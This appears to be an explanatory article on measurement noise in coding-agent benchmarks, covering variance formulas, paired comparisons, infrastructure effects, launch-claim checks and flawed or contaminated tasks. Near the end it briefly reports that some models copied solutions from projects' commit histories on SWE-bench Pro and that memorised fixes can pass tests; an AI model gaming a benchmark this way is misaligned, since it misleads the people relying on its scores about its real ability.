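Scores near zero can look stable simply because the agent keeps failing. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tests whether agents can improve code without changing what it does, and reports mostly small spreads over five runs. One agent, running on GPT-4.1, had an improvement score of exactly 0.0 in every run.

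The best evidence on frontier models comes from *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), which asked agents to build 32 web applications through ten successive requests each. *EvoWeb* ran seven closed models three times each. The standard deviation of the main score, on a scale of 100, was 0.4 points for Anthropic's Fable 5, 2.3 for its Opus 4.8 and 4.3 for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna. Strong models can therefore be noisy, at least on long tasks where an early mistake lowers the credit for everything after it. It is less clear whether the models differ in noise. Nukrai and colleagues call these estimates coarse, and Bartlett's test gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the results are compatible with all seven models being equally noisy.

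A benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages out much of the noise that a team using an agent for one job would see. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six agent–model pairings 52 times and measured quality by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

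Almost all of this noise came from the agents' work. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained some of the finished programs from scratch, the scores changed by no more than about 0.0002. Based on the gaps they observed, they estimate that telling apart two agents on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Large effects were still visible, since every run that followed the task's rules improved on the starting program. Repeated runs also helped produce a better program, as keeping the best rule-abiding result of three raised the median AUC by 0.0081.

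### Differences in the test set-up

All these experiments try to hold the settings fixed and measure what still varies. Two published scores may also come from different set-ups, and repeating the runs doesn't remove that difference. The scaffold alone can have a very large effect. In the KTH experiment, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues don't explain the gap, though R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per attempt and nano-agent allowed 500.

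Scores also depend on computing resources, even when the model and scaffold stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a 2026 study by Gian Segato, used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line terminal. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system had treated that amount as a hard limit and shut down any container that exceeded it, even briefly. Segato ran the same Claude model under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit. The score rose by six points (p < 0.01), and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

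The gain had two causes. Up to three times the recommended resources, errors fell but the score did not change significantly (p = 0.40), because most crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping agents solve tasks. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics with the standard library and never reach the limit. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another, even when both run on identical machines.

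The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Over 227 problems with ten attempts each, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Anthropic gives no p-value for this result. If the noise per task was similar to that of the median configuration in the KTH experiment, the difference has a standard error of about one point, so chance could account for it. The Terminal-Bench result is much stronger evidence. Segato also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on the model's servers, but did not measure this.

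Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups are documented and match. It also asks benchmark developers to specify both the resources a container is guaranteed and the higher limit at which the system shuts it down. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 with changes to 28 tasks, some of which had failed because of mismatched resources. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits Segato with devising the method for calibrating resources for a later version and running the experiments.

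## Which published comparisons survive the noise

Most leaderboard readers want to know how an agent would do on similar tasks it hasn't attempted. Repeating runs on the same tasks can't show this, because a different selection of tasks might have been easier or harder for that agent. Task-sampling noise is the variation in a score from drawing different sets of equally suitable tasks.

### Two sources of variance

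Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a large, unseen population of possible tasks. With N tasks and K runs, the variance of an agent's average score is then

V_task/N + V_run/(NK)

V_task measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task. V_run is the variance of a single attempt, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), averaged over the tasks. SWE-rebench's published standard error estimates the square root of the second term only.

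For Claude Opus 4.6 on the February edition of SWE-rebench, variation between tasks adds far more to the standard error than variation between runs. The model solved 34 of the 57 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none, so V_task is about 0.20 and V_run only about 0.03. The standard error is √(0.20/57 + 0.03/285), or 6.0 percentage points. If the score is meant to describe similar tasks in general, the published ±0.66 therefore becomes roughly ±6, and the 95% interval around 65.3% is about 54% to 77%. Unlimited runs would reduce the standard error only to 5.9 points.

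Even this figure assumes that the tasks are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller reported a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping of questions and 0.44 without it. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 repositories, so a similar correction may be necessary there.

### Comparing agents task by task

The gap between two agents' scores can be measured much more precisely than either score, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. If both agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy selection raises both scores and has little effect on the gap. A paired comparison uses this by averaging the per-task differences in their results.

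Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the results that SWE-bench publishes for each task and submission. The two leading entries on Verified, from submissions made between 2023 and 2025, each solved 396 of the 500 tasks:

| | Second entry solved it | Second entry failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First entry solved it** | 378 | 18 | 396 |
| **First entry failed** | 18 | 86 | 104 |
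| **Total** | 396 | 104 | 500 |

Only the 36 tasks on which the entries disagree affect the gap. The paired standard error is √36/500, or 1.2 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives √(2 × 0.792 × 0.208/500), or 2.6 points, so pairing more than halves the noise. To pass an exact test at the 5% level, one entry would have to solve at least 25 of the 36 tasks, for a lead of 14 tasks, or 2.8 points.

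Liu and colleagues ran this test, known as McNemar's test, on every pair of neighbours among the top thirty entries. None of the 29 gaps was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. On the original benchmark of 2,294 tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Entries further apart on Verified were often distinguishable too. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed at the 5% level, although only 41 did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

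Liu and colleagues warn that their tests omit run-to-run noise because each entry ran only once. But by Miller's formula, single-run differences between tasks already include both run-to-run noise and noise from the choice of tasks, if attempts at different tasks vary independently. Single runs can't show how much repeated runs would reduce the noise.

Few laboratories publish results for each task, so outsiders often need an approximation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that with one run each, the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to

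√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the typical score of the two models. Wang explains the pattern with a model in which most tasks are either very easy or very hard for an agent. The variance of a single attempt then averages p(1 − p)/2. If two agents have the same chance of success on every task, each contributes that amount to the difference, and the sum is p(1 − p). For the top thirty entries on Verified the rule gives 1.8 to 2.0 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points implied by the typical number of disagreements between neighbours.

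Wang also found that in paired data, run-to-run noise usually exceeds task-sampling noise. Averaging several runs can therefore make a comparison much more precise, even though it did little for the Opus 4.6 score alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, two models scoring near 50% need a gap of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified that began from the same model. The gap between their scores was 1.7 times its standard error with one attempt per task, and 3.5 times after averaging results from five successive stages of training.

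### More runs or more tasks

The variance formula also applies to the gap between two agents, with V_task and V_run now describing the differences. Suppose V_run is 0.15 and V_task is 0.05, in line with Wang's second finding:

| Tasks | Runs per agent | Attempts per agent | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.8 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 |
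| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 |

For the same number of attempts, adding tasks improves precision more than adding runs, because new tasks reduce both terms of the variance. In this example, one run on 500 tasks is more precise than any number of runs on 100 tasks. Extra runs make sense when good tasks are scarce or expensive to prepare. If preparing a task costs as much as c attempts, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to use about √(c × V_run/V_task) runs per task, which is five with the variances above and c equal to 8.

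*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the November 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks written by working engineers, shows that five runs are not always enough to separate two models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, and Pigott and colleagues called them statistically tied. The paired 95% interval for the 3.6-point gap runs from −1.4 to +9.7. The two models' results on individual tasks have a correlation of only 0.42, so pairing reduces the standard error from 3.7 to 2.8 points, a smaller reduction than on Verified.

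Run-to-run noise accounts for only about a fifth of the remaining variance. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval from about ±5.6 to ±5.0 points, and the 3.6-point gap would still not be significant. If the gap stayed the same, roughly 240 such tasks with five runs each would make it significant. The choice of tasks matters even more for single scores, whose intervals are ±3.3 to ±5.5 points when they allow for other tasks and ±0.4 to ±1.9 points when they cover only run-to-run noise.

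A scoring rule could also have produced the gap. Pigott and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times with Opus 5.5 and never with Astra. Counting those 27 runs as zeros would lower Opus 5.5's score to about 63.9%, almost exactly equal to Astra's. Zero is the lowest score those runs could have received, and unfinished work might have earned partial credit.

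### Testing the launch claims

On September 1, 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 first on SWE-bench Verified with 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 second with 96.4%. The gap is three tasks in 500, or 0.6 points, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.8 points given by Wang's rule. The lead would not be significant even in the most favourable case, where DeepSeek failed every task that Opus failed and three more (p = 0.25 in an exact test). All 88 listed scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which is consistent with single runs. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

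Laboratories now often average several runs for their own models. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 reports averages over five trials but copies competitors' figures from those companies' publications. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* (2026) reports that Google averaged five runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified, using an internal scaffold. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google ran its own models and took the other scores from the public leaderboard.

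OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the best model for software engineering to date" (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). It supported this claim partly with results from DeepSWE, a 113-task benchmark separate from the DeepSWE-preview model in the KTH experiment. Vellum republished the scores, which were 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither percentage matches a whole number of tasks out of 113, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or left some tasks out.

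The table applies Wang's rule to these and other launch figures. Anthropic's scores come from R&D World (2026), and Google's from Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*.

| Publisher | Comparison | Benchmark | Tasks | Gap (points) | Standard error with one run (points) | Clear of the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 over Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 10.8 | 1.6 | Yes |
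| OpenAI | Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 20.4 | 6.1 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSWE | 113 | 1.4 | 4.2 | No |
| OpenAI | Astra over Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 1.9 | 6.1 | No |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash over Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Under 100 | 0.3 | Over 3 | No |

Averaging five runs would divide these standard errors by at most √5, and even then none of the three small gaps would reach twice its standard error. Google's Terminal-Bench score, which Vellum calls the most consequential number of the launch, is ahead of Opus 5's by less than a third of a task.

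Other benchmarks can still support a claim that fails on SWE-rebench. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 17.2 points, with a paired interval from 11.8 to 22.1. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also supports Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, with scores of 65.5% ± 6.2 and 45.3% ± 6.3. The gap is more than twice the combined error, even without pairing. The next four models in Mercor's list, from Opus 4.8 down, are within 4.5 points of one another, which is too close to rank them given the error bars.

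These calculations don't account for differences in set-up. Marie (2026) traces several rows of the September launch tables to other companies' announcements and public leaderboards in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, so the tables don't report a single controlled experiment. On AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3% for the same model, a difference too large for run-to-run noise to plausibly explain.

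How refusals are handled can also change a score. Fable 5.1 declines some tasks related to security or biology, and Vals AI let other Claude models attempt those tasks instead. Counting them as failures lowers Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 85.0% to 79.0%, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

### The cost of repeating runs

One run of Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified costs about $645 at the $1.29 per task that Vals AI reports, and five runs cost about $3,200. A laboratory launching a model can afford that, but a small team that tests a new prompt every day may not. Five runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, at $0.10 per task, would cost about $250.

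The independent tester Artificial Analysis averages three attempts per task in its *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, which combines results from three benchmarks of 132, 66 and 124 tasks into one index. On a set of 657 workflow tasks, it makes only one attempt per task, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This fits the variance formula, since a large set needs fewer repeats. Small gaps in the coding index are still unreliable with three attempts. If each component were a pass-or-fail test with scores near 50%, Wang's rule would put the standard error of the gap between two index scores between 1.7 and 2.9 points.

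In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) proposes that developers comparing two versions of one agent run only the most informative tasks. DeepSWE's published data contain four runs per task for dozens of combinations of model and reasoning setting. Conn repeatedly drew one of the four runs for each combination and measured how strongly each task's result correlated with the full benchmark score. Only 22 of the 113 tasks kept a correlation of at least 0.5 in 95% of the draws. DeltaSelect ranks tasks this way, gives partial credit for the share of required tests that pass, and selects tasks from the top of the ranking until it reaches a fixed budget.

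In a trial with GPT-5.6 Luna, 13 evaluations cost $27.86. The revised instructions that Conn adopted cut the cost per evaluation from $4.18 to $1.75 (p = 0.008). The estimated score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). A small subset can therefore be enough to detect a large saving but not a six-point change in quality. Conn recommends the method only for comparisons during development, because a few selected tasks lack the breadth of the full benchmark.

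Publishing the result of every attempt takes almost no effort and lets outsiders run paired tests on existing data. Liu and colleagues, for instance, analyzed 254 submissions without running any models. A team that can't run more attempts can also report a tie.

### Flawed tests and memorised answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tasks and contamination, not noise, as the reasons OpenAI gave up the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In one case, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or details of the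 task text for some tasks.

More runs don't fix either problem, because a test that requires an unstated name will reject the same correct solution each time, and an agent that has memorised a fix can pass on every run. Both problems can even make a score look more stable. Repeated runs did help OpenAI decide which tasks to inspect, but the engineers still had to read those tasks.

In the scores that Vals AI published, Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human. Either those tasks are easier than the reviewers thought, or the model knew details that the issues leave out. Contamination might make the leading entries do better on older tasks. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this, but a task's age is only a rough guide to whether a model has seen it.

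OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

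Whether noise or these faults matter more depends on the size of the gap. Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 are only 0.6 points apart, so noise alone is enough to dismiss their ranking. Fable 5's 10.8-point lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro is far too large to be noise, so its validity depends on whether the tasks are sound. About 30% of them are broken, which could in principle account for the whole lead, though Mercor's separate result makes that unlikely.

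Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should publish scores without an audit trail. The trail would list what reviewers checked and removed, any requirements that are tested but not stated in the task, the steps taken against leakage and the remaining uncertainty. It would also give a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI and Anthropic already acknowledge part of the problem, mentioning possible memorisation in footnotes to the benchmark scores in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 release.

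OpenAI published the findings of its SWE-bench Pro audit without saying which tasks it had judged broken, so outsiders can't use them to recalculate scores on the sound tasks. Recalculating on the roughly 510 sound tasks would reduce precision only slightly, raising the standard error of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 from 1.6 to about 1.9 points.
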